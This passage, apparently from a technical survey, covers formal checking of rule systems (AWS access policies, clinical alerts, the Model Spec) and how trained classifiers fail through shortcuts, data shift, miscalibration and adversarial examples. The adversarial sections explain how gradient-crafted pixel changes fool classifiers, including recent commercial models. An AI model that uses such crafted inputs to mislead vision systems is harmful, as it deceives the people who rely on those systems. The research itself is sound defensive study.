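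An engineer can also state a property, such as "no patient with low kidney function gets more than the standard dose", and use a solver to look for a patient who violates it. If R1 comes before R2, the solver returns the heavy patient under 65 with failing kidneys, who gets a double dose. A search for gaps and conflicts would miss this case.

### Access rules at Amazon

Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses solvers to check the rules that control who can use its customers' files and computers. Customers write these rules in "access policies", which have nothing to do with learned policies. Each rule allows or denies certain requests. AWS grants a request if at least one "allow" rule matches it and no "deny" rule does:

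$$\Big(\bigvee_{s \,\in\, \text{Allow}} s\Big) \land \lnot\Big(\bigvee_{s \,\in\, \text{Deny}} s\Big).$$

Amazon's tool Zelkova translates access policies into formulas of this kind and compares them. In *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, Backes, Bolignano and colleagues give the example of a university course. Students should be able to read the exam, and teaching assistants should be able to read both the exam and the answers. Somebody instead writes a policy that lets everyone read everything in the course folder, except that students can't read the answers. A solver can find requests that this policy allows and the intended one doesn't, even though the policy may look about right. Students can read other files in the folder, such as the class roster, and anybody outside the university can read the answers.

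By 2018 Zelkova was running between a few million and tens of millions of times a day. In a sample of a million questions, it answered 99% within 160 milliseconds. Amazon's use later grew to a billion solver queries a day. At that scale even rare delays matter, because if the solvers run out of time, Amazon treats the storage folder being checked as public and may block access to it, which can lock out legitimate users.

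A proof about a logical model of software is useful only if the model matches the real software. Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine*, checked this match for requests that depend on several access policies at once. They ran about 1,500 test cases through their model, through the software that grants access, and through a program they had written from Amazon's public documentation. The model and the software gave the same results every time. The program based on the documentation missed two edge cases, and Amazon changed the documentation.

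Somebody also has to decide which property to check. Many customers want to know whether their files are public, but "public" has no obvious definition. Zelkova's definition depends partly on whether the number of internet addresses with access exceeds a threshold (D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, 2024, *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies*). A customer's files could therefore be "not public" and still be open to people who shouldn't see them. Amazon also found that it couldn't expect most customers to write their own properties. It built a service that lists who outside an account has access, and the customer decides whether each entry is intended.

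### Consistent rules can still be wrong

Robodebt's averaging formula would have passed a check for gaps and conflicts, since it returned exactly one fortnightly income for everyone it covered. If somebody had written down the legal requirement that each payment depend on actual income in that fortnight, a solver could have found the fault by returning a person with irregular earnings as a counterexample. But officials willing to write down that requirement would hardly have needed a solver to see that averaging violated it.

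In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) wrote eight rules that judge a chatbot's answers to produce training data for another model. The SMT solver Z3 proved that no two rules with different verdicts could apply to the same answer. But one rule labels an answer as harmful if the user asked for a method or steps on a sensitive topic and the chatbot gave substantive information instead of refusing. The rules don't distinguish dangerous instructions from a safe and useful alternative, so they can label a safe answer as harmful. Lyu and Rahmani say that their consistency check doesn't establish that the rules are right.

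### Rules written in English

Solvers need rules in a formal language, but organisations write many of their rules in prose. Translating prose into logic can erase the difference between "may", "should" and "must". *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) therefore leaves the rules in English and uses a language model to look for conflicts. It applies this method to the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its language models should behave.

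They extracted 405 rules, which form over 80,000 pairs, and grouped related rules into 32 sets so that the model didn't have to compare every pair. To report a conflict, the model had to describe a concrete situation in which both rules applied and explain why no response could satisfy both. For example, a user might ask the assistant to add comments to broken code and want only code in return. One rule forbids changes the user didn't ask for, while another requires the assistant to produce code that runs.

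The model reported 13 conflicts, and the researchers confirmed five of them, a precision of 38.5%. Each confirmed conflict cost about \$11, so the method is cheap despite the eight false alarms. Its recall is unknown because nobody has a complete list of the conflicts in the document.

Other systems use a language model to draft formal rules and a solver to check them. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) extracts rules from policy documents, then searches for cases where one rule requires what another forbids. *MANTRA* (2026) compares a formal description of the steps a document permits with a set of compliance checks, using a solver to look for sequences of actions on which they disagree. This can catch a mistake in either the description or the checks, but not a misreading of the document that both share.

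### Test cases and past cases

The usual way to check whether rules do what people want is to have experts label a set of test cases. This finds different faults from static checking, as Preece, Talbot and Vignollet showed in *Evaluation of Verification Tools for Knowledge-Based Systems*. They took a 207-rule system that monitored satellite batteries, planted about 25 faults in each of three copies, and tried a consistency checker, a completeness checker and a set of test cases. Each method found roughly a third of the faults, but the three together found over 70%.

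Wrong numbers were especially hard to find. If somebody mistypes the age in R1 as 56 instead of 65, the error creates no new gap or conflict, and only a test patient aged 56 to 64 with low kidney function would reveal it. The satellite researchers' test generator did not deliberately pick values near such thresholds, and even its largest set of cases was designed to run only 46% of the rules.

Testing also took the most time. Analysing the results for one copy took about two hours with the consistency checker, half a day with the completeness checker and two days with the test cases. The researchers could take the correct answers for the test cases from the original, fault-free system, but a real project would have to pay experts for them.

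Replaying past cases takes less work. Whenever a maintainer changes a rule, a program reruns stored cases and reports every result that has changed. EMYCIN, a tool for building systems like MYCIN, already did this with cases whose results an expert had approved. Replay can still catch faults that newer methods miss. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) tested whether two language models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, could identify which existing coding rules conflicted with a new one. Neither named the conflicting rule in five attempts. Rerunning a recorded input exposed the problem at once, because a calculation that used to return 29.75 now produced an error. The test covered only one conflict, so it doesn't show how often the models fail. Replay also preserves any mistakes in the stored answers.

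### When users override the rules

Once a system is running, users' overrides can also point to faulty rules. Hospital prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, drug interactions and doses, and doctors can usually override these warnings. If they almost always override the warnings from one rule, that rule may be badly written. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed earlier research and found override rates from 49% to 96%.

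Clinicians also override valid alerts, so a high override rate does not establish that a rule is at fault. *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (Nanji, Slight and colleagues, 2014) covers 157,483 alerts, of which clinicians overrode about 53%. They overrode allergy and kidney-related alerts at almost the same rate, 77% and 78%, but reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate and only 12% of the kidney overrides. A hospital that switched off its most overridden rules would have lost kidney warnings that clinicians were mostly wrong to dismiss, along with allergy alerts that were mostly false alarms.

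Override counts also can't reveal a missing rule, because a doctor can't override a warning that never appears.

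## How trained classifiers fail: shortcuts, changed data and crafted inputs

Training a classifier can produce any rule that makes the average loss on the examples low, even one the designer would reject. The classifier has no list of rules that an engineer could check for gaps and conflicts.

Take a classifier that sorts photographs into cows and camels, with equal numbers of each. It has two cues. The background (grass for cows, sand for camels) agrees with the label in 95% of the training pictures. The animal's shape agrees in only 90%, because some animals are far away or half hidden. If the cues go wrong independently, there are four kinds of picture:

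| Background | Shape | Share of pictures |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% |
| right | wrong | 0.95 × 0.10 = 9.5% |
| wrong | right | 0.05 × 0.90 = 4.5% |
| wrong | wrong | 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% |

The background and the animal's shape indicate different answers in 14% of the pictures, and the background is right in about two thirds of those. The best classifier therefore follows the background whenever the two cues disagree. Its answers always match the background, so it scores 95% and the animal's shape never changes the result.

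If the correlation is reversed, so that the background agrees with the label in only 5% of pictures, the same classifier scores 5%, far worse than tossing a coin. A classifier that used only shape would score 90% on both sets of pictures, but training would not have selected it, because using the background scored 95% on the first set.

### Grass, metal tokens and texture

Real classifiers take shortcuts like this one. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) describe networks that recognise cows on grass but not on a beach, and that may label an empty green hillside "a herd of grazing sheep". They compare this to laboratory rats that seemed to tell colours apart in a maze but were smelling the paint.

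The simplest demonstration in "Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" uses drawings of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. A small neural network learned to classify new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved elsewhere. The network could have used shape, position or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), and testing it on pictures with the same layout couldn't show which. A convolutional network would have ruled out the position shortcut, because it applies the same pattern detectors all over a picture.

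In the cow example, the background was the more reliable cue. But models also rely on backgrounds in easy tasks that they could do well without using the background. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) studied this in linear classifiers and traced it to the way correlations like the one between background and label skew the training data. A shortcut can also be as trivial as a small patch. In an experiment from *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a patch marked the sheep in a set of training pictures, and the resulting model often mistook sheep without the patch for cows.

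It is harder to establish which shortcut a model uses. For years, many researchers believed that image classifiers relied mainly on texture. Their evidence came from pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture. Networks tended to call a cat with elephant skin an elephant, for example. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object that the texture in these pictures also covered the background and still contained contours. People in the original experiment also answered by clicking icons that showed silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

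Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time from 800 photographs. ResNet50, a widely used network, kept 80% of its original accuracy when they smoothed away the texture. It kept only 28% when they cut each picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shapes. People kept 76% after the same shuffling. Newer training methods raised ResNet50's 28% to 62%, so its original training caused much of the weakness.

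According to *MVI-Bench* (2025), shortcuts remain hard to reduce even in large vision-language models (which answer questions about pictures) when the training data contains answers without reasons.

### Changed inputs, frequencies and meanings

A shortcut does little harm while new data resembles the training data. The joint probability of an input $x$ and a label $y$ splits in two ways,

$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y),$$

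and each factor can change.

Sometimes the distribution of inputs changes but $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same. For example, a classifier trained only on clear photographs may fail to recognize a camel in fog, even though the correct label hasn't changed. Researchers test for this by adding noise, blur and other damage to standard test pictures while keeping their labels. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) points out that models with high accuracy on clean pictures can lose accuracy on the damaged ones.

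In other cases the labels become more or less common, while the inputs for each label stay the same. Suppose a shadow on a chest scan is nine times as common in patients with pneumonia as in other patients. At a hospital where 30% of the scanned patients have pneumonia, a patient with the shadow has a 79% chance of having the disease. At a hospital where only 1% have it, the chance is about 8%. A classifier trained at the first hospital will still report 79% at the second. Anyone who knows the new frequency can correct this without retraining the classifier.

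Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that had, in effect, learned how common pneumonia was at each hospital. It could identify the hospital almost perfectly, for example from a metal token visible on the scan. Because some hospitals had many more pneumonia cases than others, this alone gave fairly good predictions. The model did much worse on scans from new hospitals. It would presumably also have done worse at the old ones if their pneumonia rates had changed.

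Finally, the meaning of a label can change. In 2017 American heart specialists lowered the threshold for high blood pressure from 140/90 to 130/80. A patient with a reading of 135/85 was healthy by the old definition and ill by the new one. A classifier trained on the old labels keeps giving the old answer, and nothing about the readings shows that it is out of date. (Doctors also redefined sepsis in 2016, which affects models that predict it.)

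### Good averages and equal scores

In the cow example, the background rule and the shape rule would have had the same test score if shape had also agreed with the label in 95% of pictures. But if the background correlation then reversed, the shape rule would still score 95% and the background rule would score 5%. Which rule the network learns may depend on its design, or even on its random starting values.

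In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues found that models with equivalent test results can behave very differently in use. They call this problem underspecification. A company can therefore retrain a model with the same code and data, get the same test score, and still ship a model with new faults.

An average can also conceal a group on which the model always fails. The original cow classifier scores 100% on pictures with the expected background and 0% on the rest, but the rest make up only 5% of the data. The shortcut and the subgroup failure have the same cause here, and *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) accordingly treats them as one problem. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's posture.)

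One remedy changes what training minimises. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) replaces the average loss with the loss of whichever group $g$ is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x), y) \mid \text{group } g\big].$$

If accuracy is the measure and the groups are "expected background" and "unexpected background", this selects the shape rule. Accuracy on cows on sand and camels on grass rises from 0% to 90%, while average accuracy falls from 95% to 90%. A designer who cares about those animals will accept the lower average, but someone has to identify the groups before training starts.

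Even with the right groups, these methods may fail when the data within a group changes. Waterbirds, a standard test for them, places pictures of water birds and land birds on backgrounds of water or land. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the smaller groups, and most existing methods lost a notable amount of accuracy on the worst group. The paper also discusses an error in the original dataset, which labels three species of land bird as water birds, so some of the poor scores on Waterbirds were due to wrong labels.

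### Confidence without accuracy

A classifier could make many of these failures less dangerous by reporting low confidence when it was likely to be wrong. Most neural networks do report something that looks like confidence. They compute a raw score $z_k$ for each class and convert the scores into numbers between 0 and 1 with the softmax function:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

These numbers add up to 1, as probabilities should, but the formula doesn't ensure that they match how often the classifier is right. Researchers call a classifier calibrated if they do match, so that, for example, 90% of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence are correct.

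Training can make a classifier overconfident. For example, a two-class network might get every training picture right, with the correct class always scoring 2 points above the other. Its confidence is then 88% and its average loss is 0.13. Doubling all the scores doesn't change any of its classifications, but it raises the confidence to 98% and cuts the loss to 0.02, so training keeps scaling the scores up. If the network is right on only 90% of new pictures, with the same 2-point gap before doubling, then doubling takes its confidence from roughly correct to much too high. The loss on new pictures rises from 0.33 to 0.42, while accuracy stays at 90%.

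*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported this pattern in real networks, whose calibration got worse even as they made fewer mistakes. It recommended correcting this with temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by one number chosen on held-out data. In the example, dividing the doubled scores by about 1.8 lowers the confidence from 98% to 90%.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that newer neural networks were consistently underconfident on familiar data, which qualifies the usual claim that neural networks are overconfident. They were also better calibrated than older models when the data changed. But recalibration helped less as the data moved further from the original, and in extreme cases it made calibration worse. A likely reason is that a correction fitted to familiar data assumes a level of accuracy that the model no longer has.

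The cow classifier shows how far confidence can exceed accuracy after the data change. When it is trained perfectly on the original pictures, its confidence is 99% when the cues agree and 68% when they disagree. Its average confidence is 95%, which equals its accuracy. After the background correlation reverses, its average confidence falls only to 72%, while its accuracy falls to 5%.

Labels can also make a classifier's confidence misleading. If two of three radiologists see a tumour on a scan, a dataset that stores only the majority view records a definite tumour. A model that learns to be certain about such scans will look well calibrated against those labels, even though the radiologists disagreed. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) identifies ambiguous labels as a neglected source of calibration error in medicine and driving.

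### Certainty about noise

One might expect a network to become less confident as inputs get stranger. For a common family of networks, the opposite happens. These networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. The result is a function made of flat pieces, like a folded sheet of paper. Start at an input $x$ and move outwards by multiplying it by a growing number $\alpha$. Eventually there are no more folds, and the scores follow a single formula:

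$$f(\alpha x) = \alpha V x + a,$$

where $V$ and $a$ are fixed. The gap between the top two classes then usually grows in proportion to $\alpha$. If there are two classes and the gap grows by 1 at each step, confidence is 73% after one step, 99.3% after five and 99.995% after ten. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this almost always happens.

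A patient's weight entered in grams instead of kilograms could make a classifier highly confident despite being far from the training data, though a simple range check would catch the error. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that pixel values in photographs can't grow without limit because pixels have a maximum brightness. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proposes addressing this overconfidence by adding a class whose score dominates the others far from the training data.

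Image classifiers can be highly confident about meaningless pictures even when the brightness of the pixels stays within the normal range. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until a network was more than 90% confident that the picture showed, for example, a cat. The pictures still looked like noise. By repeating this many times, they estimated the number of dimensions, or independent directions, spanned by the set of images that the network confidently labels "cat". The set spanned about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, one for each pixel value. Real photographs of a class spanned about 10 or 20, depending on the measure.

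They also tested CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a caption. The set of images that strongly matched a meaningful caption was no larger, by this measure, than the set that matched random typing.

### Small changes that flip the answer

If such regions are everywhere, every ordinary photograph may be close to one. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that they could make a leading image classifier label a school bus or a dog as an ostrich by changing the picture so slightly that people could hardly see the difference. Researchers call these altered inputs adversarial examples.

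Random noise reduces accuracy far less than crafted changes do. On handwritten digits, crafted changes of about 0.06 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) reduced a network's accuracy to 0%. Random noise more than 15 times as large made the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Some of the crafted digits also fooled other networks, including ones trained on entirely separate data.

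Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that even a very simple model has this weakness. Consider a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Let it have 1,000 inputs and an average absolute weight of 0.1. An attacker moves each input by only 0.01, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Every one of these changes pushes the score the same way, so the total shift is

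$$1{,}000 \times 0.1 \times 0.01 = 1.$$

If the classifier labels an image "cow" when the score is above zero and "camel" otherwise, the crafted change moves a score of +0.5 to −0.5 and changes the label from "cow" to "camel". If the attacker had chosen the directions at random, most of the changes would have cancelled out, and with equal-sized weights the typical shift would have been about 0.03. The advantage of a crafted change over a random one grows with the number of inputs, and a photograph can have hundreds of thousands.

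To attack a neural network, an attacker can use the gradient in place of the weights. The gradient measures how the loss responds to a small change in each input. Goodfellow and colleagues moved every input by a fixed amount in the direction that raised the loss, and one network then misclassified 89.4% of the pictures of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. They then used adversarial training, which means training the same kind of network on a mixture of ordinary and crafted pictures. The error rate on crafted pictures fell to 17.9%, but the new network's average confidence when it made a mistake was still 81.4%.

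The success of this attack suggests that networks behave roughly like linear models over short distances. But they are not linear in the directions that lead to crafted inputs. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced the straight line from an ordinary picture to its crafted version and found that the network's function bent more often along it than along a line in a random direction. The linear example therefore explains how many tiny changes can add up, but probably doesn't fully explain why networks have these weak directions.

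### Are these bugs or features?

Many researchers first took adversarial examples for defects, caused by too little data or by the odd geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that crafted changes often exploit patterns that really do predict the label. They define a feature $f$ as useful if it correlates with the label $y$ (here $+1$ or $-1$), and as robust if it still does after the worst allowed change $\delta$:

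$$\mathbb{E}[y \cdot f(x)] > 0 \quad \text{(useful)}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta} \; y \cdot f(x + \delta)\Big] > 0 \quad \text{(robust)}.$$

A faint pattern of fine stripes could be useful but not robust if it were common in photographs of cats and easy to add to a photograph of a dog.

The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. The researchers altered each training picture slightly so that an existing network put it in a different class, then gave it that class as its label. A nearly unchanged picture of a dog might be labelled "cat", for example. To a person, the new training set was full of wrong labels. The researchers trained a new network on it and tested that network on unaltered photographs. It classified 63.3% of them correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

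Only the faint alterations linked these pictures to their new labels, so the alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of cats. In a harder version, every dog received the same wrong label, so a network that relied on the visible animal would learn the wrong label for it. The network still scored 43.7%. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both experiments and got 62.0% on the first and 33.4% on the second.

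If the patterns are real, using them may not be a mistake. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that people may miss them only because human eyes or minds are not sharp enough. But the classifier still fails a designer who wants it to agree with people about what a photograph shows.

Another objection, from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), is that Ilyas and colleagues tested the patterns' usefulness only in supervised classification. The paper proposes that a real feature should also help in other kinds of learning. *Natural Jammers* (2026) summarises the resulting view as saying that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to supervised training. Adversarial examples would then be closely related to errors caused by relying on the grass behind a cow. *Natural Jammers* also reports that these features can mislead ordinary models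 on unaltered test photographs, without an attacker.

Crawford and colleagues give good evidence that some adversarial examples are bugs. They trained several copies of a network from different random starting values, then altered pictures to fool one copy. If a change exploits a pattern in the data, it should affect the other copies too. With changes of up to 3 brightness steps out of 255, nearly 40% of the successful attacks had almost no effect on the other copies, compared with only 0.2% at 8 steps. They also built a training set from changes that did not carry over to the other copies. Networks trained on it scored 11.3% and 7.8% in the two versions of the mislabelling experiment, about the same as guessing.

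The distinction affects which remedies work. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours parameters whose loss stays low after small adjustments, cut the share of bugs at 3 steps from about 40% to 16%. It did not increase the size of the change needed to manipulate real patterns in the data, whereas adversarial training increased it about fourfold.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose that adversarial examples arise from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap. An attacker can then change many irrelevant features slightly and let the effects of their overlaps add up, much like the 1,000 small changes in the linear example. In a toy model that represented 100 features with 20 neurons, Gorton and Lewis found that more superposition generally made the model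 easier to attack and that adversarial training reduced superposition. They could show only indirect signs of the same effect in a real image classifier, because nobody has a way to measure superposition there directly.

This account and that of Ilyas and colleagues can both be true. The overlapping features may be useful, and *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) found that adversarially trained models tend to drop non-robust features, which also reduces the overlap. Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. If the "cat" region fills almost every dimension of the space of pictures, every picture of a dog is close to it. Across 18 networks, those with smaller regions were harder to fool. But this partly restates the problem, because it doesn't explain why training produces such large regions.

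### How robust are classifiers now?

Adversarial training remains the most widely studied defence, but it lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 defended models, published between 2018 and 2024, with ordinary ones. The most robust model on CIFAR-10 classified 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly, against 99.5% for the best ordinary model. When attackers could change each pixel by up to 8 steps out of 255, the robust model's accuracy fell to 75.28%. That figure may be too high, because a stronger attack could find changes that the standard ones miss. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) reports that crafted pictures have also misled recent commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 3.5.

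Resistance to small changes also doesn't mean that a classifier categorizes pictures the way people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) took four of the most robust classifiers and generated 1,008 pictures, each of which two of the classifiers labelled differently. They asked 60 people which of the two labels was right. Each classifier matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The average had to be close to 50%, because whichever label a person chose, exactly one of the two classifiers had given it. The narrow range does show that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the others.

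Seventeen other robust classifiers give a better comparison, because they were not used to generate the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

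## How a classifier's errors are detected

An engineer who wants to catch a classifier's errors can ask whether a particular prediction is wrong, whether a particular input is unlike the training data, or whether accuracy has fallen overall, and the answers can differ. Suppose the cow and camel classifier that relies on backgrounds was trained only on pictures taken in clear weather.

| Situation | Wrong prediction? | Unlike the training data? | Lower accuracy overall? |
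|---|---|---|---|
| One cow on sand among the usual pictures | yes | no | no |
| One cow in fog, with the grass still visible | no | yes | no |
| A new batch in which 95% of the backgrounds are misleading | mostly | no | yes |

Every kind of picture in the last row also appeared in training, so a search for unfamiliar pictures would miss the drop in accuracy from 95% to 5%.

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) criticised research on unusual inputs for mixing up the first two questions. Researchers in that field usually said their goal was to detect wrong predictions, but they scored their methods on whether they could recognise pictures from a different dataset. This scoring penalised methods for flagging familiar pictures that the classifier had got wrong.

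### Confidence in a single prediction

The simplest way to detect likely errors is to use the highest class probability as a confidence score. If the softmax function gives 70% for cow, 20% for horse and 10% for camel, the confidence is 70%. The engineer picks a threshold and sends every prediction with lower confidence to a person. Computing the score takes almost no extra work, because the classifier already computes the probabilities.

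To measure how well confidence separates right predictions from wrong ones, researchers use the AUROC again, with correct predictions as the positives and wrong ones as the negatives. Small software details can affect the score. Jaeger and colleagues found that storing confidences as 32-bit numbers, the usual format, rounded many very high ones to exactly 1, which erased the differences between them. Switching to 64-bit numbers raised the AUROC of one accurate network on CIFAR-10 from 0.86 to 0.95.

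An ensemble gives more information. The engineer trains several copies of the network from different random starting values and averages their probabilities. Suppose one copy gives a picture a 90% probability of "cow" and another gives it 10%, while both give a second picture 50%. The average is 50% for both pictures, but the copies disagree about the first and agree that the second is ambiguous. Entropy $H$, a measure of uncertainty, separates the two cases:

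$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m) + \text{disagreement},$$

where $p_m$ is the prediction of copy $m$ and $\bar p$ is the average. The total is 1 bit for both pictures. For the first, 0.53 bits come from disagreement, and for the second, none do.

In theory, disagreement between an ensemble's members should be high where training data is scarce, while ambiguity should remain however much data there is. Jaeger and colleagues could not confirm this. They used dropout, which imitates an ensemble by switching off random parts of one network, and the disagreement measure had no clear advantage on shifted data. Disagreement also can't reveal an error that all members share. If every copy of the cow classifier relies on the background, they will all classify a cow on sand as a camel.

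### Measuring calibration

To check whether confidence matches accuracy, the engineer sorts $n$ labelled test predictions into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence and compares the two within each bin. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of the bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

Suppose 600 predictions have an average confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 90%, while another 400 have an average confidence of 60% and an accuracy of 70%. If each group has its own bin, the calibration error is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 10% = 7%. If all 1,000 predictions share one bin, the average confidence is 81%, the accuracy is 82% and the calibration error falls to 1%, because the overconfidence and underconfidence mostly cancel. A reported calibration error therefore means little unless the bins are reported too.

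A well-calibrated classifier's confidence can be useless for finding its errors. A classifier that is right 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence for every picture has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence doesn't show which 10% of its answers are wrong.

### Abstaining on doubtful cases

A classifier that can decline to answer has two measures of performance. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. With a confidence score $g$ and a threshold $\tau$,

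$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[g(x_i) \ge \tau], \qquad \text{risk}(\tau) = \frac{\text{errors with } g(x_i) \ge \tau}{\text{cases with } g(x_i) \ge \tau}.$$

For example, a classifier might make 100 errors on 1,000 scans. If its 200 least confident predictions include 60 of the errors, sending those scans to a doctor leaves 40 errors among the other 800, so the risk falls from 10% to 5% at 80% coverage. If the 500 least confident include 90 of the errors, sending all 500 lowers the risk to 2%. Plotting the risk at every level of coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, the curve would be roughly flat at 10%.

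Researchers often compare methods by the area under this curve. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) object in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that the area gives too much weight to a few confident errors, because a single error can make up a large share of the answers at very low coverage. Among 1,000 predictions, an error at the top of the confidence ranking adds about 11 times as much to the area as one in the middle. Some of the most confident "errors" they examined involved ambiguous or mislabeled pictures.

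An alternative measure divides the number of errors among accepted cases by the total number of cases, including those the classifier declined. An error on the case with the highest confidence then counts only twice as much as an error on a case in the middle of the confidence ranking. Switching to this measure changed the top three of 13 methods on five of six datasets.

### Inputs unlike the training data

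A classifier that can only answer "cow" or "camel" cannot label a picture of a tractor correctly. The useful response is to flag the picture as neither, which researchers call out-of-distribution detection.

Softmax confidence depends only on the differences between the raw class scores $z_k$, and so ignores their overall size. Scores of 10 and 8 give 88% confidence, and so do scores of 2 and 0. The energy score keeps the size:

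$$E(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k}.$$

The energies in these two cases are about −10.1 and −2.1. Familiar pictures tend to produce large scores and therefore low energy, so the detector flags inputs with high energy.

Other detectors use the network's features, the list of numbers it computes just before the class scores. One measures the distance from a new picture's features to those of, say, the 100th nearest training picture. Another uses the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average $\mu_c$,

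$$d(x) = \min_c \,(h(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x) - \mu_c),$$

where $h(x)$ is the list of features and $\Sigma$ describes how much the features normally vary. If the features of cows have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, a picture 5 units from the average cow scores 0.25 in the first direction and 25 in the second.

Out-of-distribution detection methods usually have more trouble with inputs close to the training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, explain that training doesn't require a network to learn features it doesn't need for its own classes. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs, whose features overlapped with those of cats. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the three training classes with an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than guessing.

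They also measured how much of this error no detector could remove. For several networks, they trained a simple classifier on the network's features for both familiar and unfamiliar pictures, which gave it information that a real detector wouldn't have. Even with features from a very large vision model, its AUROC was more than 5 percentage points below perfect on a difficult dataset.

Adding an "anything else" class helps only if the engineer can guess what other inputs will appear. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It correctly rejected bottles and cans but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines. In another of their experiments, training a network to assign low confidence to outliers cut its accuracy by over 10% on altered pictures that it should still have recognised.

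Researchers often report FPR@95, the share of unfamiliar inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) tested 21 detectors on unfamiliar pictures that closely resemble the training classes. The best combination of detector and network accepted 64.4% of these pictures.

Near inputs are usually harder to detect than far ones, but not always. *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition* (2025) found that most detectors did better on near inputs than on far ones when tested on plankton images. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes a widely used benchmark whose outliers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, were sorted into near and far partly by how hard they were to detect, so worse results on its near inputs are partly true by definition.

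### Do specialised methods beat plain confidence?

Jaeger and colleagues tested softmax confidence against methods from four research fields whose methods had rarely been compared with one another. Their test data included corrupted images, new subtypes of known classes and entirely new classes. None of the specialised methods beat the softmax baselines across the full range.

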